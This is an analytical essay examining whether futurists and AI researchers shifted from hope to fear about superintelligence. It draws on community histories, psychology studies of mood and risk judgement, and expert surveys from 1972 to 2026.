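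Some of the thinkers who made preventing extinction their priority have returned to asking what a good future would look like. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi reject the view that the future must be either wonderful or worthless, and with it Bostrom's rule that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else. They think the coming century could fix in place values and distributions of power that are mediocre or merely decent, and that people can influence which ones. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* collects ideas for improving a future in which humanity survives, including some that it says may conflict with reducing the risk of extinction.

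But "holding both views" covers a wide range. Someone who gives flourishing a 90% chance and extinction 10% holds both, and so does someone who gives the reverse. If a community moved from the first position to the second, fear would have replaced much of its hope, even though every member could still say they expected one or the other. Surveys have found such mixed expectations among AI researchers too, but only repeated surveys that ask for probabilities can show which way those expectations have moved.

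### Whether the old forums changed

One objection to this account is that if the optimists moved to Singularity University, venture capital firms and AI companies, then the places they left did become more fearful, which is the claim the account was meant to rebut.

The objection holds for the Singularity Institute, which set out in 2000 to build superintelligence quickly, ran a largely cheerful conference for seven years, and afterwards did neither. Even when hopeful members leave a community without changing their minds, their departure changes what newcomers hear. If a forum has 80 hopeful members and 20 worried ones, and 60 of the hopeful members leave, the next person to join will hear from as many worried members as hopeful ones. Some later members may be persuaded by what they read, so a division in the community can lead to real changes of mind later.

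The objection is weaker for the Extropians. When Vita-More announced the 2026 debate on the extropolis list, where some of the old circle still write, a subscriber welcomed it as "an Extropian festival". The best-known individuals also went in different directions.

| Person | Earlier view | View by 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Reach the Singularity as fast as possible (1996) | Halt the development of superintelligence worldwide |
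| Max More | Surge ahead, but carefully (1996) | Much the same, with legal liability as the main safeguard |
| Ray Kurzweil | The Singularity in 2045, with real dangers on the way (2005) | Still hopeful, and still expects the Singularity in 2045 |
| Nick Bostrom | Safety matters far more than speed, if future people count (2003) | A delay of a few years at most is often best, if only existing people count |

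These four are famous partly because they hold strong views, so they can't represent thousands of ordinary subscribers. But they do rule out the simplest version of displacement, in which the whole generation that was hopeful in the 1990s became afraid.

Andreessen and Altman are weaker evidence that the community divided than they seem. As far as the record here goes, neither belonged to the circle around More in the 1990s, so their optimism shows that the hopeful view gained new and richer advocates, not that the old ones moved elsewhere. They also had companies and investments to promote, and might well have been enthusiastic about AI if the Extropians had never existed.

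The remaining optimists came to present their hope as a reply to pessimism. In 1996 More told his readers to dismiss gloom. By 2023 he was answering it point by point, in an essay whose title set "existential opportunity" against his opponents' "existential risk". Andreessen wrote a manifesto of optimism that was largely about enemies, and his firm still promotes it that way. The firm described the manifesto as a challenge to the "prevailing pessimistic narrative" around technology when it introduced *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a repeat of Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), on 1 January 2026.

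## The case that futurists followed the mood of the wider culture

If pessimism about technology is as widespread as Andreessen claimed, futurists may have picked it up from everybody else. On this view, their forecasts become more or less optimistic along with the people around them, regardless of how the technology is developing.

Around 2020 Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, said he felt some nostalgia for the "Old Optimistic Era" of transhumanism. His example was a 2006 article responding to critics who said that ending ageing would overcrowd the planet. Its calculations showed that the Earth could easily support 100 billion people. As Sotala remembered the plan, engineers would first cure ageing, then use nanotechnology to end scarcity, and eventually make it a violation of the laws of physics to harm anyone. They would also need to deal with existential risk at some point. By the time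 he wrote, people with similar energy were handing out bed nets against malaria, or urging one another to quit their jobs and help build a safe AI before somebody else built one that killed everyone. He suspected that the old hopes had been mostly wishful thinking.

Others have similar memories. A reply to *Requiem for a transhuman timeline* describes a five-year-old asking whether everyone has to die. The child's mother answered that "we'll fix aging before you get old", and that otherwise the family would bring the child back. The family was signing up for cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Memories like this are hard to use as evidence about how a movement changed, because the person remembering has also grown older.

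One person who replied to Sotala suggested that the change probably reflected a general drift towards pessimism. In this view, futurism had been just as gloomy in the 1970s, had become more hopeful in the 1980s, and would probably become hopeful again once the culture did. Unlike the other explanations, this one implies that the fear is a phase. Another person disputed that there was much gloom to explain, saying that the effective altruist researchers in Oxford were fairly optimistic about the future but found the risks more practical to work on.

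### Emotion in the headlines

The best long-run measure of the public mood comes from newspapers. In *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (2022), Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt analyzed 23 million headlines that 47 popular American outlets ran between 2000 and 2019. They used one language model to classify each headline as positive or negative, and another to label it as neutral or as expressing anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. They averaged the results for each year.

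The share of headlines expressing fear rose by 150% over the period, anger by 104% and sadness by 54%, while the share of neutral headlines fell by 30%. The share expressing joy rose until 2010 and then fell. Headlines overall became more negative, and did so faster after 2010.

The labels are rough. The second model matched the human raters' label only 39% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. But pairs of human raters agreed only 36% of the time, so the task itself is vague. The model could not recognise surprise at all, and the researchers dropped that category. Rozado and colleagues argue that errors on single headlines matter much less when averaged over hundreds of thousands of headlines a year, and their simulations support this.

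Constant error rates would tend to make a trend look smaller. Suppose that 4% of headlines express fear at the start and 10% at the end, a rise of 150%. A model that catches 40% of them, and wrongly labels 5% of the others as fearful, would show a rise from 6.4% to 8.5%, or about a third. The published rise could be too large if the error rates changed, for example because harmless headlines came to use more alarming words. The mix of outlets also changed, since some that were popular in 2019 did not exist in 2000. The researchers checked whether this mattered by looking at 18 outlets whose headlines were available throughout, and found much the same pattern.

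American headlines very probably became more fearful while futurists were becoming more worried about AI. But editors choose the headlines and have a commercial reason to choose frightening ones, so readers may have felt no worse in 2019 than in 2000.

Direct figures on public confidence are scarcer. According to *Rediscovering progress*, an undated essay, over 80% of Americans were optimistic about the future around the year 2000 and gave technology as the reason. It adds that majorities now expect living standards to fall and expect automation and AI to do harm. The essay seems to take these figures from different surveys, which may have asked different questions. Two points in time also can't show when confidence fell, and the claim that futurists followed the public mood depends on that timing.

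### AI had its own booms and disappointments

Muehlhauser (2016) offers a competing account of the 1970s and 1980s. Muehlhauser, who had left the Singularity Institute and was working for Open Philanthropy, read several histories of AI and traced many old predictions to their original sources. He concluded that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the failure of earlier forecasts.

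Good's predictions show how expectations receded. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

American military funding for AI research fell in about 1973, and the British government ended its support at all but two universities after a critical report. The oil crisis also began in 1973. Anyone who was gloomy about AI in 1974 could have been responding to events in the wider world or to the state of the field, and a chart of moods can't show which.

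The recovery of the early 1980s has a similar problem. Companies were excited about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task, but Muehlhauser thinks this excitement had little to do with human-level AI. One such system helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The dates are also uncertain. One of the histories Muehlhauser read puts the boom at roughly 1975 to 1985, which would include half of the gloomy decade.

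He also found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. If that collection is typical, there is little evidence of what futurists felt about AI in the 1970s and 1980s, and the supposed cycle rests largely on general impressions.

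The progress of AI research can't fully explain the futurists' mood either. The Extropians were at their most hopeful in the early and middle 1990s, when AI was so out of favour that software companies avoided the term. If futurists had only been responding to research progress, they should have been pessimistic. Their hope more likely reflected the confidence of the decade, or how little attention they paid to what AI could do at the time.

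### How a mood could change an estimate

The wider mood matters only if people's feelings can change what they believe about a danger. Psychologists have tested this many times, though seldom on AI. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported that people who had just read a sad news story gave higher estimates of other risks, including risks unrelated to the story. The explanation depends on this effect, which could make a newspaper reader upset by a murder or a war more afraid of AI.

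A general mood of gloom should raise many fears at once, so it does not explain why Yudkowsky became more afraid of superintelligence while nanotechnological weapons lost their central place in his argument.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a general feeling of liking or disliking it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. This would explain why people tend to rate technologies they see as highly beneficial as low in risk, and those they see as less beneficial as high in risk. That pattern is surprising because risky technologies that bring little benefit tend to get banned, so the risky ones that remain should usually be useful.

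If that is right, people should rely on the feeling more when they have little time to think. The researchers asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Half of them had about five seconds for each rating. Hurried students who thought something more beneficial than their classmates did also tended to think it less risky, with an average correlation of −0.37 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). The relationship was weaker among the unhurried students, with an average correlation of −0.12.

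In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each passage dealt only with risks or only with benefits. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention benefits. Passages about high benefits also lowered the perceived risk.

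Individual students' ratings fit the prediction less well than the averages did. The rating that the passage had not addressed moved as the researchers predicted in only 34% of the trials, stayed the same in 44%, and moved the opposite way in 22%. In many of the trials where the prediction failed, the passage had not changed the student's mind even about the subject it discussed.

The finding has held up fairly well. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and found the same effect for three of the four kinds of passage.

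| What the passage described | Average change in the other rating, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
| High benefit | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risks hardly changed (a fall of 0.14) |

Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feelings produced the results. Readers might infer that a heavily monitored industry must be worth having, or they might take "risky" to mean roughly "bad". Other research they cite suggests that risk judgements depend more on how easily people can recall examples than on feelings. Among their American participants, risk and benefit ratings were more closely linked in those who reported a better mood. But hardly anyone reported feeling bad, so this result is weak evidence of how a gloomy decade affects people.

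The affect heuristic describes futurists badly in any case. If they judged AI by whether they liked it overall, those who feared it most would expect the least benefit from it. But many of them also have the highest hopes for it. The students relied on the heuristic most when they had five seconds per item, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom have spent decades on the question. The heuristic may better describe someone who first encounters AI in a headline.

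Reading a frightening paragraph also lowered the average benefit rating by only about one point out of ten, measured minutes later, whereas Yudkowsky reversed his whole view of superintelligence. Repeated exposure to frightening articles might conceivably produce a change that large, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Fear and anger

A bad year can make people afraid or angry, and the two emotions may have opposite effects on how they judge risk. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more chances. This held whether the emotion was part of a person's ordinary disposition or induced by the researchers. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. Lerner and Keltner attributed the difference to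 the sense of certainty and control that comes with anger but not with fear.

In the largest of the studies, 601 participants estimated how likely various events were to happen to them compared with other people. In another, participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease, one with a certain result and the other a gamble.

Lerner later applied the idea to the attacks of September 2001. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), people who were mainly angry about the attacks gave lower estimates of the risk of further attacks than people who were mainly afraid, and wanted tougher policies. The same event therefore pushed estimates in two directions. To predict how it affected futurists, we would need to know whether they were mainly afraid or angry, and nobody seems to have studied this.

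In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, published in December 2025, Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's four experiments, using 780 American participants. They confirmed the pattern for general optimism, good events and ambiguous events, but not for bad events or, overall, for willingness to gamble. They left out the fourth experiment, in which the original researchers induced the emotions, so their results show only which dispositions go with which expectations.

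Details in a draft of the paper weaken the simple contrast, so an angry public will not reliably be optimistic. Angrier people were slightly less optimistic (a raw correlation of −0.15) because they also tended to be fearful and unhappy. Anger was associated with optimism only after Lu and colleagues controlled for fear and happiness. Even then, angrier people were more pessimistic about bad events such as having a car stolen or getting cancer. *Context explains divergent effects of anger on risk taking* likewise notes that angry people think bad events that match their emotion are more likely.

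In the draft's results, emotion also mattered more when it was unclear how likely an event was or how far anyone could control it. The coefficient linking fear to optimism was −0.36 for these ambiguous events and −0.14 for clearer ones. Superintelligence is about as ambiguous as a future event can be, so if mood influences any forecast, it should influence futurists' forecasts of superintelligence.

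People's estimates of how likely good events were to happen to them had almost no relation to their estimates for bad events (a correlation of −0.01). With the other emotions controlled for, hopeful people expected more good events but no fewer bad ones. These were ordinary events like a new job or a broken bone, and AI may be different. But the results suggest that fear can rise without reducing hope, even in people who have never thought about superintelligence.

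### Hinton's mild depression

A person's own temperament may matter more than the mood of the times. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said techno-utopians and techno-pessimists differ in disposition and mood and don't really disagree about the technology. He put his own worry about extinction down to being "mildly depressed".

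The remark was probably half a joke, and a depressed man can still be right about a danger. If taken seriously, the remark helps explain why people with the same information disagree. Kurzweil, More and Yudkowsky lived through the same decades and read many of the same authors, but reached very different conclusions. A mood common to the whole culture cannot explain that difference.

But temperament is a poor explanation of change. A group with the same members and the same temperaments should be about as gloomy in 2015 as it was in 1995. Similarly, if Hinton had always been a little melancholy, something else must explain why he raised the alarm in May 2023, when he left Google over his fears about AI.

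Temperament could produce a change in mood indirectly, by shaping how people react when superintelligence starts to seem close. In a group split evenly between optimists and pessimists, everyone can treat superintelligence as an amusing topic while they think it is a century away. When they come to think it may be ten years away, the optimists start planning for very long lives and the pessimists become too anxious to sleep.

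Fisher and Severini also give a reason to think that feelings could influence people's views here. They study the earlier question of whether AGI will transform society at all, and argue that people answer it mainly from general beliefs about how history and technology develop. Knowing a great deal about current systems does not settle it. But this doesn't justify classing those beliefs as simply optimistic or pessimistic, because a person can have good reasons for a theory of history.

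### Smaller cultures with their own moods

The wider culture may also be too broad a unit to explain futurists' mood, because people absorb the mood of those they see every day. Academics have long been suspicious of optimism about technology, while a venture capitalist who expected most new things to fail badly would not last in the job. A futurist who went to work at a university and one who joined an investment firm could come to feel differently about technology under the influence of their colleagues, even though both saw the same headlines.

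Some readers of one rationalist forum complained that it was becoming alarmist. One said that visiting it raised their stress for the day and taught them little that was new. This reader had always trusted the forum's judgement, and so could not tell whether other members were exaggerating or they themselves were in denial. Fear can spread this way among a few thousand people while most of the public is concerned with other things.

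If local moods count, the explanation can cover the split between hopeful and fearful futurists, which a single national mood can't explain. But it also becomes much harder to refute, because some nearby group nearly always has a mood that matches.

### Setting the dates side by side

The simple version of the explanation can be tested, because it predicts that turns in futurists' mood will follow turns in public confidence. Five turns stand out between 1996 and 2023, along with three shocks: the collapse of technology shares that began in March 2000, the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008.

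| Turn among futurists | What was happening around them | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1996: More restates optimism as a principle, and Yudkowsky wants the Singularity as fast as possible | A long boom, with most Americans optimistic around 2000 | Good |
| 2002: Yudkowsky decides that his own design would have killed everyone | Two years after the dot-com crash and one year after the attacks | Good on the date, poor on the reasons he gave |
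| 2010: the Singularity Institute sets out its case for danger, and Goertzel answers the "Scary Idea" | The aftermath of the financial crisis, with joy in headlines about to decline | Partial |
| 2014: *Superintelligence* appears, and famous people soon start warning about AI | An economic recovery, but increasingly negative headlines | Depends on the measure |
| 2022–2023: ChatGPT appears, and AI researchers sign a public warning of extinction | The after-effects of the pandemic, and high inflation | Possible, but ChatGPT is a much closer cause |

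The timing of Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002 fits this case best, but other evidence counts against it. The change came soon after the dot-com crash and the September 11 attacks. However, he attributed it to an idea about optimization, and the people around him did not change their minds with him. Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and the first Singularity Summit took place in 2006. The article that reminded Sotala of the Old Optimistic Era also dates from 2006. If the crash and the attacks had ended futurists' optimism, it should have been harder to find five years later.

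The financial crisis is no better an explanation. Kurzweil and his colleagues founded Singularity University in 2008, the year of the crash, and the Summit of 2010 had a very cheerful programme. The Institute's warning of that year restated ideas that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had developed by 2004, when the economy was growing.

Joy's essay is another awkward case. *Wired* published it in the spring of 2000, just as technology shares were starting to fall, but Joy traced his alarm to a conversation in the autumn of 1998, during the boom. Publishing the essay a few weeks earlier or later could have changed whether it seemed a product of confidence or of its collapse, even though his reasons would have been the same.

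Whether the wider culture's mood was darkening in 2014 depends on the measure. The American economy had been growing again for about five years, so economic confidence would lead us to expect more hope about AI, not more fear. Headlines fit the rise in fear better, because they had been growing more negative at a faster rate since 2010. However, Rozado and colleagues found that change of pace in overall negativity and in anger, sadness, disgust and joy, and reported none for fear. Fearful headlines had been increasing since 2000, so they give no particular reason why alarm about AI spread in 2014 rather than in, say, 2006.

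The warnings of 2023 came soon after advances in the technology. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the extinction statement appeared in late May 2023, the same month that Hinton left Google. Fisher and Severini recount that within two weeks of the statement, the UN Secretary-General cited the developers' alarm in a call for global rules. The public, already worn down by a pandemic, may have been readier to listen, but the people warning it had just seen what the new models could do.

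Even the matches prove little, because five turns and three shocks will often coincide by luck. Suppose a turn counts as a match if it falls in the year of a shock or in the two years after it. Those windows cover 2000 to 2003 and 2008 to 2010, which is seven of the 28 years from 1996 to 2023. A turn placed at random then has a 25% chance of matching, and the chance that at least two out of five will match is

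1 − 0.75⁵ − 5 × 0.25 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 37%

The record contains two matches, in 2002 and 2010. Adding the pandemic to the list of shocks gives a third, in 2022, but a long enough list of disasters would cover almost every year. The choice of turns is just as flexible. Someone who chose 2005, 2006 and 2008 would conclude that futurists become more hopeful after a crisis.

The long-term trends are no more reliable as evidence that futurists followed the wider culture. Fear in headlines rose between 2000 and 2019, and worry about AI rose among futurists over roughly the same years. But any two things that rise over the same twenty years will appear closely related, and both would also appear related to the spread of broadband.

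People also sometimes react against the mood around them. Yudkowsky took his early optimism partly from a book that Pournelle had written to rebut the gloom of the 1970s, and Andreessen presented his 2023 manifesto as an answer to decades of pessimism. If a gloomy culture can make some futurists gloomy by influence and others cheerful by reaction, then a gloomy culture is compatible with whatever futurists believe. The reply to Sotala avoided this problem because it included a definite prediction, that futurism would become hopeful again when the culture did. However, the accelerationists became prominent before the culture had become hopeful.

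The wider mood could most easily have influenced futurist communities through their new members. Someone who joined the Extropians in 1996 had grown up with the end of the Cold War and a technology boom, whereas someone who joined a rationalist forum in 2016 had grown up with terrorism, a financial crisis and increasingly fearful news. The later recruit might find the same argument about superintelligence easier to believe. To test this, a survey would have to ask members when they joined and how they felt about dangers unrelated to AI. If recent recruits were more worried about everything, the culture probably contributed, but if they were more worried only about AI, the arguments or the technology would be the likelier cause.

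## Did fear rise and hope fall? The evidence from surveys and texts

A survey can show whether fear replaced hope only if it asks about both. Suppose the members of a futurist mailing list think, on average, that superintelligence has a 30% chance of turning out very well, a 65% chance of turning out somewhere in the middle and a 5% chance of turning out very badly. Twenty years later, they put the chance of a very bad outcome at 20%. The extra 15 points could have come from the chance of a very good outcome, from the middle, or from both.

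| Invented example | Very good | Middling | Very bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Later, if fear was added | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Later, if fear displaced hope | 15% | 65% | 20% |

If fear was added to hope, the members still see a 30% chance of a good outcome and have only become less sure of an ordinary future. If fear displaced hope, that 30% has halved to 15%. A pollster who asked only about disaster would see the same rise in both cases, from 5% to 20%. A single score, the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of disaster, would fall from 25 to 10 if fear was added and to −5 if it displaced hope.

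### Early polls, from 1972 to 2013

In the oldest poll on the subject, from 1972, Donald Michie asked computer scientists when intelligent machines would arrive and how great the risk was that they would eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered the question about risk called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. A good many experts therefore expressed worry long before the Extropians existed.

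*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked people at a conference on such risks in Oxford in July 2008 for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median guess for human extinction was 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from molecular nanotechnology weapons, 4% from war, 2% from an engineered pandemic and 19% from any cause.

Most of the people at the conference specialised in dangers other than AI. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many of them answered, and they excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. The median chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was 5%, the same as for extinction, whereas natural pandemics were given a 5% chance of killing a billion people and a 0.05% chance of causing extinction. The participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill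 a billion people would probably kill everyone. But nobody asked them how likely AI was to go well, so the survey can't show whether their fear came at the expense of hope.

A survey at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009 had the same gap. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, questioned 21 people at this meeting of AGI researchers. They asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to pass as human, came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Four people gave a probability above 60% in all three cases, and the other answers varied enormously.

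All but four of the participants were doing AI research, and their comments suggested that the hope of a good outcome motivated much of the work. The sample is tiny, and the response rate is unknown. Participants answered on paper and not anonymously, which may have discouraged some from admitting how worried or excited they were. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* adds that people at such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will arrive.

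Sandberg and Bostrom asked about good outcomes as well in January 2011, at another Oxford conference, this one on machine intelligence. They collected 35 forms, from about 41% of participants. Each person divided the probability among five possible outcomes of creating machines at or above human level, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The extremes got more weight than the middle. Sandberg and Bostrom explain in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) that many individuals put a lot of weight on both extremes, so the pattern did not come from a split between optimists and pessimists.

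That is the most direct evidence from the period that one person could hold both expectations. In the same poll, expecting human-level AI later correlated strongly (0.8) with expecting its effects to be neutral. People who thought it was far off seem to have had less hope and less fear. Both results are weak evidence because they come from 35 forms filled in by a self-selected audience, and Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the survey with "a large grain of salt".

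Müller and Bostrom asked four groups a similar question in 2012 and 2013. They told people to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Of the 549 people asked, 170 (31%) replied.

| Group | Replies | Extremely good (average) | Extremely bad (average) | Both extremes together |
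|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 31% | 6% | 37% |
| The most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 20% | 8% | 28% |

The AGI group was the closest to the futurist communities. Its members assigned more than half of their probability to extreme outcomes, while the most-cited researchers assigned just over a quarter. The AGI group thought an extremely bad outcome three times as likely as those researchers did, and also thought an extremely good one more likely. An average across all 170 people would not show this difference.

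Some of the difference may come from who was asking. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, and the request for answers mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, so worried people may have been keener to reply. That would inflate the fear in those two groups, but it doesn't easily explain the AGI group's hope.

### AI researchers in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023

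None of those polls was repeated in the same form. The first long series with fixed wording began in 2016, and it covers AI researchers in general, few of whom belonged to the futurist communities.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the surveys of researchers who published at leading machine learning conferences. Respondents must assume that unaided machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with extinction as the example.

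In 2016, 352 researchers took part in the survey. In 2022, 738 did, or 17% of those contacted, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, from October 2023, which had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the average answers for that year.

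| Average probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the average chance of an extremely bad outcome rose by five points, while the average chance of an extremely good one fell by three. The change combines the two invented cases, since some of the new fear replaced hope and some replaced more ordinary expectations.

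A small minority could have caused most of this rise. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share of researchers who gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely bad outcome rose from 3% to 9%. If the extra 6% of respondents gave 70% on average, and similar people in 2016 would have given 5%, they alone would have raised the overall average by about four points. The median stayed at 5%, and a quarter of respondents in 2022 still answered 0%.

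In these surveys, AI researchers did not become more afraid after ChatGPT's release, even though they came to expect advanced AI sooner. They completed the 2022 survey between June and early August, months before the release. By the 2023 survey, which followed ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI, the average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome had fallen from 14% back to 9%. Over the same period, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

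But a different question in the same surveys showed no fall. When AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the average was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. Only 149 people answered it in 2022, so the earlier figure is imprecise. Both averages are also much higher than 9%, perhaps because people give a disaster a higher probability when they consider it alone than when they divide 100% among five outcomes. A survey that asks only about extinction may therefore make experts look more frightened than one that also asks about good outcomes.

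In 2023, the average chance researchers gave to an extremely good outcome was four points lower than in 2016, while the average for an extremely bad one was the same. The medians suggest a bigger change. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked researchers nearly the same question in a survey that began in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The median respondent gave 20% to an extremely good outcome and 2% to an extremely bad one. In both 2022 and 2023, the medians were 10% and 5%. But people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 20% to 10% when only a few change their answers. Zhang and colleagues also used a slightly weaker definition of human-level AI for most respondents.

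They summed up the answers in a score, which runs from +2 if everyone is sure of an extremely good outcome to −2 if everyone is sure of an extremely bad one. For 2016 it works out as

2 × 0.27 + 0.30 − 0.14 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.52

Zhang and colleagues found 0.59 in 2019, not a significant change. The same sum gives about 0.29 for 2022 and 0.39 for 2023. It gives 0.51 for Müller and Bostrom's most-cited researchers in 2013, though only 29 of them replied. AI researchers seem to have been mildly hopeful for most of a decade and then somewhat less so, without becoming pessimistic on balance. The score counts human extinction as only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance, which few people who worry about extinction would accept.

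### Hopeful researchers who expect a chance of disaster

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, many respondents had both hopes and fears. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68.3% of respondents, but 48.4% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

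About a third of respondents were net optimists who saw at least a 5% chance of catastrophe (48.4% of the 68.3% who were net optimists). They made up most of the 57.8% of respondents who saw a chance that large. It would be fair to report that more than half of AI researchers see a real risk of extinction, but that would give a poor idea of their mood.

Their views on speed were just as mixed. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster than the current rate, 35% chose slower and 27% chose no change. Support for safety research did not follow the same pattern as fear. The share who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and stayed at about 70% in 2023 even though the average chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell.

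### Whether worried researchers were more likely to reply

Five out of six researchers did not reply, so the results could be misleading if frightened people were the most eager to answer. This is a common criticism, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes it in its title. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025, answers it in detail. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and most respondents could earn $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

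Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only about 10% called the subject a particular interest. Activists are therefore unlikely to explain the 5% median, though a few very high answers can raise the average.

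The wording of a question probably matters more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. A respondent who writes "5%" may only mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". If surveys repeat the same wording, a change in even these vague answers can show a change in mood. The 2008 Oxford survey and the 2023 survey of researchers can't be compared this way, even though both produced a median of 5%.

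### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 answers are now three years old, a long time in this field. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

The most promising newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 and plans to run for three years. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) returns to a first-round question about AI's effect on human society by 2040, which panelists answer by comparing AI with past technologies. A higher answer can therefore mean that they expect AI to matter more without having become more hopeful.

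The panel has since forecast AI's dangers and benefits in separate rounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covered the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. The next round, in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits. Its forecasts suggested that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy and prevent more than a million deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. These hopes are real but far smaller than the ones that fear is supposed to have displaced. Ten more years of life would be a major achievement for medicine, but the Extropians hoped to live for centuries.

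Wording has also caused problems for the panel. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the forum post that announced the panel, a reader objected that the Institute had presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later say that events most resembled the rapid scenario. The Institute corrected its report.

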